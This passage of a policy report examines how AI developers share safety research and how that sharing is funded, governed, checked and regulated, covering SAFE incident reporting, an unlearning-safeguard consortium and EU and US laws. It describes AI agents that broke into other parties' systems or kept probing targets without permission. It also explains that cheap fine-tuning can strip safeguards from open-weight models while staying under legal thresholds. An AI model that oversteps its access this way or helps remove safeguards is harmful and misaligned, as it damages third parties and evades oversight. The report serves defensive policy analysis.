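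Base Labs also plans a "Data Foundry", which would publish training tasks that only rich laboratories can now afford. It hopes this will reduce the pressure on open-weight developers to distil closed models. That could well work, but better training tasks also make models more capable, including at hacking. A partnership should budget separately for capability and safety, or capability work may absorb most of the staff. Judging by the six publications, this may already be happening.

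### Who may publish, and when

Base Labs promises to publish its results "without exception", including negative ones. This is a good default, since it is useful to know when a safeguard has failed. But taken literally, the promise would require the laboratory to publish a cheap new way to strip the protections from every open-weight model on the day it discovered one. Its founders also write that they will release results, methods and data "whenever possible", which leaves some room for delay. A written rule for delays would be better, because partners are likely to disagree if they have to negotiate one during an emergency.

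The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, works mostly in private. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, member firms agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A company that finds a jailbreak can then warn the others before it spreads. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies also share information through the Forum to detect customers who distil their models in violation of their terms.

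Secrecy makes companies more willing to admit to flaws, but a developer that hasn't signed has no right to see what they exchange. If OpenAI tells Google about a weakness that also affects Z.ai's models, Z.ai's users remain exposed. In a later version of the page, *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum says it means to refine the system in a way that supports collaboration with the wider field. It has also begun to publish more, including a draft jailbreak framework that open-weight developers could also use. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026.

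Some companies share a tool but withhold the findings behind it. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit launched in February 2025 with support from Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. It maintains free software for companies that moderate online content, including Osprey, a system from Discord for investigating suspicious activity. In October 2025 OpenAI worked with ROOST on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that reads a written policy and judges whether content breaks it. Pistilli and Kaffee, in *Toward Community-Governed Safety*, welcome the model but point out that OpenAI did not disclose the policies its own safety systems use. A small company can therefore run the classifier but has to write its own rules on, for example, questions about viruses, without knowing what OpenAI has learned from its customers.

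### SAFE and the sharing of incidents

The most detailed publication rules come from the Alliance's Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the companies that drafted the proposal. Members would report incidents confidentially, and SAFE would look for recurring failures and publish ways to prevent them.

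Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the duties. Members would have to report any case in which an AI system broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence. Believing that the target was a simulation would not excuse a member from reporting. Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and meet three deadlines:

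| Deadline | What the member owes |
|---|---|
| Four business days | A confidential first report to SAFE |
| 30 days | A preliminary factual report to the public, when appropriate |
| 90 days | An update on repairs |

The July intrusion can be used to test these rules, although OpenAI is not a member. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, its first report would have been due on 24 July and its public report on 19 August. OpenAI went public three days before the first deadline and published its full report a week after the second, so the deadlines would have changed little. The near-miss rule could have made a much bigger difference. If the warning signs that an OpenAI team noticed in late May had counted as a near miss, other companies might have heard about them in June, a month before the break-in.

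SAFE's reviews would also examine whether a cloud, testing, data or tool supplier had undermined the expected controls, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). Such a review would be a good way to settle the dispute between Frontier Security and AISI over Kimi K3's access to the internet. The draft suggests addressing unintended access to real systems by blocking network connections by default and automatically stopping an agent when its permissions are unclear.

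Supporters compare SAFE to NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its flight recorder. But American pilots have a strong reason to use NASA's system, because the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. SAFE has no such safe harbour, so a company that reports an incident could be giving evidence to anyone who later sues it. Julien Soriano, also of Nvidia, says that there has been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. Security firms do routinely exchange information about attacks, but mostly about attacks on themselves, which are easier to disclose than attacks by their own agents on others.

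The Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026), published in May before SAFE existed, argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are separate tools, and that confusing them can produce rules too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight. SAFE would combine private exchange, notice to victims and public reports in one body. This could work if each has its own rules, which the three deadlines partly ensure. However, a company is unlikely to be frank in a confidential report if it expects the same staff to write the public one.

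The Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still lists SAFE as a request for comments, so SAFE has not yet produced any findings. A good next step would be for the five drafting companies to follow the rules voluntarily for six months and publish how many incidents and near misses they reported.

### Who owns the results

Ownership is simple when the result is a piece of software. Mistral released Shieldstral under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the work and covers the contributor's patents in it. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, Hugging Face has offered Safetensors, its safe format for storing weights, to the PyTorch Foundation. Handing a widely used format to a foundation reassures competitors that the owner won't change the terms once they depend on it. That reassurance matters more now that Nvidia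 is buying Hugging Face.

In joint research on models, a closed laboratory may bring unpublished training code, which it will want to keep. The partners may also train a model with dangerous knowledge to practise removing that knowledge, and nobody should publish that version under any licence. It is therefore best to list at the start what each partner already owned, what the partners will release, and what a named custodian will keep secure.

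The partners should also agree on how to describe the results. AE Studio (2026) announced that its GRAM model resisted simulated attackers who tried to train the dangerous knowledge back in. This is true of the experiments, but the press release does not indicate how small the attacks were. Requiring any public claim about resistance to include the size of the attack would fix this.

### Who pays

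A partnership with one funder lasts only as long as that funder stays interested. Base Labs describes itself as a research lab "by Baseten", a company that has raised more than $2 billion. But if Baseten has a bad year, a safety project that brings in no customers would be an obvious thing to cut.

Pooled funds are safer, and both closed and open developers have paid into them. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants to improve the security of open-source software. The seven donors it listed include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, although two of the seven are owned by others on the list. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million from the founding companies and several philanthropists, and the Forum announced more grant recipients in December 2025. ROOST raised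 $27 million for its first four years.

These sums are small for companies that spend billions on computing, for the same reason as in the four-developer example. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own products on open-source software, so they gain directly when someone fixes it, but they gain much less from a safeguard for other companies' weights. Özcan and colleagues, in their article on whether open-weight models can be safe, call for more targeted investment in tamper resistance, which will probably get only the money that donors reserve for it.

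Membership fees can track members' ability to pay quite closely. At the Agentic AI Foundation, another Linux Foundation project, a platinum member that already belongs to the Linux Foundation pays $350,000, while a silver member with fewer than 100 employees pays $5,000. The foundation counts the employees of the ultimate parent company, so a big firm can't pay the lower rate through a subsidiary. Hugging Face would therefore pay as part of Nvidia once the purchase closed. Eight platinum members, the most the foundation allows, would bring in $2.8 million at the $350,000 rate. Fees like these would cover a secretariat and some testing, but not training a large model.

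### Who may join

More than 100 organisations belong to the Alliance, but Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had still not joined. Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from Nvidia's list of founding partners. The Alliance therefore lacks both the laboratories that discover dangerous abilities first and the developers of most of the strongest open-weight models. Its members are mainly companies that sell, secure or use AI.

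The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Amodei said Anthropic had not joined because he was concerned that people could turn open-weight models into weapons. It would have been awkward for him to sign the founding statement, in which the Alliance asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said in October that the company was trying to get ahead of the debate on regulation. A group that lobbies for one side will have trouble recruiting the other for research, even if its tools are good.

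A journalist asked Weatherford whether the Alliance was only symbolic. He replied that its success depends on the people who take part, and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants. He admitted that companies will always ask whether sharing is best for them. The number of applicants shows that the Alliance is popular, but another hundred software companies would not make up for the absence of Anthropic or Z.ai.

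Nvidia's better answer was to give up control of the Alliance, which moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, five weeks after its launch. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it troubling that one company had largely directed the group, and wondered why Nvidia hadn't made the move from the start. The SAFE proposal also recommends that no single vendor control its findings. That safeguard will matter once Nvidia owns Hugging Face, because two of the five companies named as drafters will then have the same owner.

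The Linux Foundation is neutral between vendors, but it favors making weights public. It signed Nvidia's open letter, and in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) it asked policymakers to encourage open models. It also acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", whereas Nvidia stresses in its statement that the risks are not unique to open systems.

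The closed laboratories are forming their own group. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents. The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027. If both it and SAFE go ahead, an incident like the one in July could fall between two reporting systems, because the attacker's developer would belong to one and the victim to the other.

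Companies do work together across these lines when the task is narrow and they all gain from it. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation announced Akrites, in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI work with Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and others to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software. Founding members contribute engineers as well as money. People from IBM and Anthropic also co-chair the technical committee of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which writes security guidance. The companies absent from the Alliance therefore seem to have stayed out more because of its politics than because they refuse to work with rivals.

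A partnership can also accept contributors whose employers aren't paying members. Under OpenSSF's *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023), a governing board oversees the money, but anyone may take part in the technical work. This would suit university researchers and small developers, and might let Chinese engineers contribute to a method even if their companies couldn't join.

### What rivals may share

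Competition law rarely forbids joint safety research, but it limits what the partners may agree to. In 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the largest American car makers over a joint programme on pollution controls that had begun in the 1950s. The companies had shared their patents without charge, but the government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the equipment, and to install it only on dates that suited them all. They settled without admitting the charge. AI developers could face a similar suit if each promised not to adopt a safeguard before the others were ready.

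American law is otherwise fairly lenient toward joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh a project's benefits against its harms rather than condemning it automatically. Partners that notify the government within 90 days of signing an agreement are liable only for actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose a case. The Act doesn't protect exchanges of price, cost or sales figures that the research doesn't require. The European Union's 2023 exemption for research agreements covers competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, provided they can all use the final results. Partners above that limit can still cooperate, but their lawyers have to justify the agreement on its merits.

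Rivals can usually share attack methods, test results, code and reports of flaws, but they should not share prices, customer lists or release plans. The Forum's exchanges about distillation need more care than those about jailbreaks, because some of the customers they help detect are also members' competitors. An agreement to withhold every model until a safeguard works would carry the most legal risk, even if it made people safer, so a government should impose that rule if it is desirable.

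### An outline agreement for the durable safeguard

The four developers could use these lessons to build the safeguard that none of them would fund alone. They should start with virology, which is easier to separate from a model's other abilities than cyber skills are. They would study whether a developer can delete a large model's knowledge of dangerous virology so thoroughly that determined outsiders can't cheaply restore it.

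The project would cost 8, as before, and run for a year:

| Stage | Work | Cost | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–4 | Train a model of 7 billion parameters with removable knowledge, turn it into an assistant and delete the knowledge | 1.5 | Holds up as well as a filtered model against retraining on 300 million tokens |
| Months 5–10 | Repeat with 70 billion parameters | 4.5 | Holds up as well against 3 billion tokens |
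| Months 11–12 | Let outsiders attack the larger model by any method, then publish the results | 2 | None |

The first model is about the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, so the partners could use that study's published models for comparison. They strengthen the attack as the model grows, which avoids the main weakness of the GRAM experiments. If the first stage fails, the partners stop, publish the failure and recommend ordinary filtering. They finalize the tests before training begins, and no one who helped build the safeguard helps judge it.

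A would provide most of the computing power, C would provide the model design, and D would provide some staff. A government institute would hold the dangerous text and the only copy of each model that still contained knowledge from it. University researchers would carry out the attacks. Computing time would count towards each share just as money does, at a price fixed in advance.

The payments assume the same values for the safeguard as before. Because C and D gain twice as much as A and B, they pay twice the percentage of their budgets:

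| | Budget | Payment | Share of budget | Value received | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2.5 | 5% | 3 | 0.5 |
| B | 30 | 1.5 | 5% | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 15 | 1.5 | 10% | 6 | 4.5 |
| D | 5 | 0.5 | 10% | 6 | 5.5 |
| Hosts and a public fund | – | 2 | – | – | – |

Each partner gains more than it pays, and none pays more than a third of the total, so the project could probably survive the loss of any one funder. The partners would pay stage by stage, so if the first stage failed, A would have spent less than 0.5. A's gain is the least certain because it depends on A being able to sell full and reduced versions of a model to different customers. If that market never appears, duty will have been A's only reason to pay its 2.5.

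D could still refuse to join and use the published method for free. Denying D the safeguard would defeat the purpose, since its models would then be the dangerous ones. The partners should offer members benefits they can withhold from non-members, such as a say in the tests, early access to the code and help in fitting the method to their own models. Members would pay nothing until pledges covered the whole first stage, so the first company to sign would not risk paying alone.

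The partners would publish their methods, code and results, including failures, within 60 days of each stage. If the attackers found a flaw in models already in use, the partners could delay publishing the details by up to 30 days to warn hosts and developers. They would keep the dangerous text secret. An outside reviewer would settle disputes over what else to withhold, and could announce that a dispute had occurred. Each company would keep the technology it brought and license the new results, along with any patents needed to use them, to everyone.

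A foundation would hold the money, and anyone could contribute to the technical work that didn't involve the dangerous text. Five groups would have one vote each: closed laboratories, open-weight developers, hosts, outside researchers and the public fund. Changing a test or a deadline would take four votes. A and B would share a single vote because C would have little reason to trust a test that they could rewrite. A might object because it pays the most, but it can leave after any stage.

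The agreement would let every company release its models when it liked and adopt the safeguard before its rivals. It would also let C ignore the finished safeguard, which adds cost and complexity to a training run. The partners could make the safeguard cheaper to use, but under competition law they would be unwise to promise one another that nobody would publish a model without it.

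## Making the shares binding and checking them

A government can impose rules that rival developers would be unwise to agree on among themselves, such as a ban on publishing models without a safeguard. So far legislators have mostly required tests, documents and incident reports. The main laws are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three base a developer's duties mainly on how much computing power it used for training, and much less on whether it publishes the weights.

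### What the EU requires

Under the AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Most must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. Developers of open-source models are exempt from these last two duties. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and must publish the weights with information about the model's architecture and use. The developer doesn't have to publish its code or training data, so these requirements are looser than the usual definition of open source.

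The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines are stricter about licences, excluding those that forbid commercial use or require some businesses to buy a separate licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably fail because it requires some hosts to make a separate agreement.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), as Gomes (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

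| Duty | Open-source, no systemic risk | Other models, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, including simulated attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
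| Protecting the model against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

The last two duties suit closed models better. An open-weight developer can't report what happens when others run its model on private servers, and protecting the weights from theft is useful only until it publishes them. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply, and Özcan and colleagues report that it addresses the reporting problem. The code encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that use their models.

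These duties began in August 2025, though developers of older models have until August 2027. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but that would do little about copies people already have. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concern high-risk uses of AI and keep the duties for models.

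### What California and New York require

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report their risk assessments when they release a model. Every developer of a covered model must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

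California's definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The framework has to address security only for unreleased weights, which leaves developers free to publish.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The original bill would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have stopped some open-weight releases, but the amendments removed this ban. According to Tam's *United States*, the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

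### An open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose developer C trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes its weights worldwide under a permissive licence. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses 160 billion parameters for each token and learns from 31 trillion tokens would need about that many operations.

C's model is at three times the EU threshold, so C owes every duty in the table despite its permissive licence. C must also notify the Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model doesn't have systemic risk. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. C could avoid most of these obligations by clearly excluding the EU from its licence, but under the Commission's guidelines, a business that then built the model into a product for the EU market would take on the developer's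 duties.

The same model is at 30% of the threshold in California and New York, so C has no obligations under either law, however dangerous the model is. If C tested it thoroughly for the EU, Californians would benefit anyway, but neither state could require C to publish the results.

The EU guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original computing power, which here means 10²⁵ operations. Retraining C's model on half a million tokens, as in the GRAM experiments, would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one twenty-millionth of that. Using 300 million tokens, as in *Deep Ignorance*, would still take only about one part in 35,000. Someone could therefore strip out the safeguards and upload the result while staying far below the threshold.

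Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need almost no computing power. A rule based on computing power works better for regulating legitimate companies. If a firm trained C's model for another 8 × 10²⁵ operations, it would become a provider in the EU. The total would then be 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which would also make the firm a frontier developer in California.

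One alternative, a draft statute by Dean Ball, treats whoever fine-tunes a model as its developer. This closes the gap, but it would also make a bank an AI developer if it fine-tuned a model on its customer letters. It would be better to assign duties according to what the modification does. Anyone who removes safeguards or adds a dangerous ability, and then shares the result, should owe the duties that go with that change.

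The thresholds also need to be updated over time, because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing power, and a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. The Commission can amend its threshold or designate a model below it as having systemic risk, while California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Where the law stops short of research

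None of these laws requires a developer to do safety research for anyone else. The EU's comes closest, because a developer that must reduce systemic risks may have to invent a method for doing so, but the developer can keep that method private. In California and New York, companies mainly have to write down their practices, follow them and report failures. California's SB 53 also created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but that is the state's task and depends on funding.

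SB 53 offers one indirect way to make a company's share binding, because large developers can face penalties for breaking their own frameworks. If a closed laboratory promised in its framework to fund tests of tamper resistance every year, that promise would have some legal force. The laboratory could later drop it, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

*Position* (2025) makes a stronger proposal, that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also have to release a small "analog" version, distilled from it and trained with the same data and objectives. Outsiders could study the small model's internals and share what they learned. This is one of the few proposals that would require a closed laboratory to give other researchers something useful. But a fault in the large model might not appear in the small one. Some laboratories would also object that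 releasing a distilled model gives rivals part of what the laboratory paid to develop. A small model with strong cyber skills would itself need testing before release.

### The proposals in Washington

American federal policy is still mostly voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September. Under the accord, internal and external auditors would assess safety. The White House has since set 31 December as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external auditors. Several of these companies publish weights, but the leading Chinese developers did not sign.

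*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The comparison mentions no separate rule for open weights, but the bills would affect open-weight developers in different ways. The table also includes the draft that Anthropic circulated in October.

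| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who could block it | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government | In the July text, publishing weights can require a new risk assessment |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government, by refusing approval | Developers would presumably need approval before publishing |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | Testing comes first, and liability might continue after publication |
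| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Weights could be public before the court rules |

The July version of the first bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists releasing a model's weights among the substantial modifications that can call for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold a model through its API for a month would therefore probably have to reassess the risks before releasing the weights, which is sensible.

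The same text limits the use of marginal risk as an excuse. A developer may disregard dangerous information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source isn't an AI model. So C couldn't defend a release by pointing out that Z.ai's model already gives the same answers. This would prevent a gradual drift in which developers use each release to justify the next, though it would also count some releases as risky even though they add almost no risk.

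Two other features would weaken the bill. The regulator could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, although a lower threshold would be needed if developers are getting more ability from less computing power. The bill reserves its licensed assessments for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The lighter duty to publish a framework begins at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. A small company could publish a very dangerous model without being subject to either requirement.

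Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two original sponsors, announced a revision in November. The revision would override only weaker state laws, widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

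The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would affect open-weight developers most. Approval would be the last chance to stop an open-weight release, so evaluators would have to test modified copies of the model as well as the original.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. American officials are unlikely to work inside Moonshot's offices in Beijing, so the bill would need another way to test Chinese models. Most of its measures also wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Based on the gaps measured this year, developers could by then have published open-weight models stronger than today's best closed ones.

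Anthropic's draft bill would work worst for open-weight models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of failing to block. A ruling a week after the weights were public would be nearly useless. Amodei has since gone further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his outline of 30 November includes independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models. That would be much closer to his July call for testing all capable models, open or closed.

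Narrower bills have their own gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if training cost over $100 million and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Many open-weight models would not meet the revenue threshold, and even if they were covered, nobody could shut down private copies. The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to review a powerful model before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that developers could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects developers from endless delay but is risky for open-weight models.

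### China's draft export controls

China approaches the problem through trade law. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a 16 October draft of controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models and agents. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website, app or API.

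The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and exporters of other open-source technology would get a simpler licence. Models that people can already download would therefore stay available. It is less clear whether a new model would need the simpler licence for its first publication. If it did, Chinese officials could examine the model before it is published, which is the only time an examination can still make a difference.

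China's commerce ministry lists preventing misuse as one aim, but the published outline doesn't oblige Z.ai or Moonshot to test what a modified copy could do. Officials could make an export licence a safety check by asking for such tests, but they could equally use it to keep valuable technology at home. For now, the exemption means that other countries can't rely on China to stop a dangerous release and will have to make rules for the businesses under their own jurisdiction.

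### Liability for developers, hosts and modifiers

Liability, unlike a licence, does not require anyone to decide in advance whether a model is safe. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that there is no precedent on whether publishing a powerful open-weight model that later enables a large attack would count as negligence. The firm also thinks a rule based on capability is easier to justify in law than one based on openness.

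The case for making the developer pay is that it can do the most to prevent harm before release and can foresee that users will remove the safeguards. One objection is that the developer would be paying for crimes that strangers commit, perhaps years later. Another is that some developers would stop publishing weak, useful models as a precaution. Liability also has little effect on a company that couldn't pay. If developer D has a budget of 5, that is the most it could lose, so it has the same financial reason to be careful whether its model would cause harm worth 10 or 200.

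The person who removes a model's safeguards deserves more blame than anyone except the attacker, but is often anonymous or has no money. Hosts are easier to find. MacCarthy argues that US law can reach repositories such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that run large models, so banning a dangerous open-weight model is less hopeless than people think. But if a repository were liable for every model it stores, the safest choice would be to remove anything unfamiliar.

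The EU will soon test some of this with its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers software and treats a business that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist's model would therefore be exempt, while a company that built it into a paid service could be liable. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a business in Hugging Face's position after the July intrusion would have to rely on other law.

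It is probably fairest to hold each party liable for failing to take precautions it could have taken. A developer should pay if it skipped filtering or worst-case tests that a careful developer would have done. A modifier should pay for harm from the dangers it added. An inference provider should pay if it ran a capable model without monitoring, and a repository if it kept distributing a model after learning that it was dangerous. Companies that publish highly capable models should also have to carry insurance, because otherwise small companies could take large risks with other people's safety without being able to pay for the harm.

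### Whether restriction makes people less safe

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk instead of reducing it. People who can't get a model legally may turn to informal copies, foreign providers or smuggled hardware, and regulators would then see less of what they do. Countries with little computing power would also become more dependent on a few foreign companies. He cites a count showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer GPUs, the chips that run most AI models.

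His evidence for displacement comes from related cases. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million in restricted Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that their colleagues were using prohibited public AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, and weights are much easier to smuggle than chips. But neither shows that restricting weights led to more harm. The survey is about office workers, and many of the banned tools they use run on closed models.

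The argument is strongest against banning models that people already have. A ban on GLM-5.3 would leave every existing copy in place and mostly inconvenience honest users. The argument is weaker against a rule that stops a dangerous model from being published at all, because there are no copies yet to smuggle. MacCarthy would add that even an imperfect ban makes a model unattractive to ordinary companies, and that offshore providers are a reason to seek agreement with China. Gomes's point about alternatives still matters, so a government that blocks a release should offer vetted researchers, hospitals and small countries some other access to a capable model.

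Gomes wants to keep weights widely available and build safeguards into the chips that run them. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in regularly with a licensing authority. The most capable models would run only on approved installations. He acknowledges practical problems, such as the fact that existing chips will stay in use for years. A more serious problem is that removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing power to show up in a record of large training runs, which is the same gap he identifies in the EU's rules. Also, a model that can run only on approved installations is no longer open-weight in the ordinary sense.

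### How an outsider can check a company's share

Someone has to check whether each company is doing its part, whatever the law requires. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that outsiders had no way to verify whether companies followed their safety frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. Meta, for example, had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own framework.

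Safety frameworks are a limited guide to whether a company is doing its share. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares published policies from companies including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The shared elements include thresholds for dangerous abilities, security for model weights, limits on deployment and conditions for stopping it. These are a useful checklist for how a company treats its own models, but a laboratory could have all four in place without ever having helped anyone else. Four other kinds of evidence are more useful for judging its share.

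| Evidence | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods that others have made work on models the company did not train | Counting papers rewards publicity |
| Spending | Safety research as a share of budget or computing power | Ordinary product work can pass as safety research |
| Access granted | How many outsiders get in, what they may publish and whom the company refused | The company may choose friendly evaluators or narrow topics |
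| Evaluations released | Results published before release, with the attacker described, and tests that others can rerun | A weak attacker makes any model look safe |

Spending is the hardest part to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The company dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. Outsiders could not have discovered this from OpenAI's publications. An auditor with access to the company's records could check such a promise in a few days, so the auditors that American developers are now hiring should report computing power for safety research as a percentage of the total.

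Percentages matter because comparing total contributions favours rich companies. In the outline agreement for the durable safeguard, A pays more than C but contributes half as large a share of its budget. An outsider who assigns duties by capacity should look mainly at the percentages, while one who assigns them by benefit should also consider what each company gets back.

Released evaluations are the easiest to check, since anyone can read them. The main question for an open-weight model is whether the developer tested modified copies. RAND's review found that such tests are rare. For a closed model, the main question is whether outsiders took part and could publish their findings. In both cases, comparing the company's results with those of an independent tester such as CAISI helps. The company should be able to explain a large difference, though the difference doesn't prove dishonesty.

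### What the safety indexes measure

Independent indexes do some of this checking, though most focus on the safety of a company's own products. Gray Swan's comparison, for example, can show that Nvidia's Nemotron is easier to hijack than Google's Gemini, but it gives a company no credit for publishing a defence that others use. SaferAI's company ratings cover how well developers identify, analyse and control their own risks, and they also leave out help to others.

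Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, came first in the 2025 edition with 95. Disclosure helps other researchers, but a company could score well by describing its work thoroughly without doing any safety research that others could use.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring a company's share. Its December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators, and the highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. One indicator covers the safety research a company publishes, and another covers its support for outside researchers, such as funding, mentoring and access to models. A third covers whether the company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which matters most for open-weight developers.

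The index credits help given to others in only two of its 35 indicators. Both belong to a category that also covers the company's plans for controlling much more powerful AI, and a reader who sees only the overall grade can't tell how much a company has contributed. A separate grade for help would solve this. It should reward a closed laboratory when others use its methods successfully, and an open-weight developer when outsiders find and fix faults using data it published. It should also account for size, so that a small institute such as Ai2 could outscore a company with a hundred times its budget.
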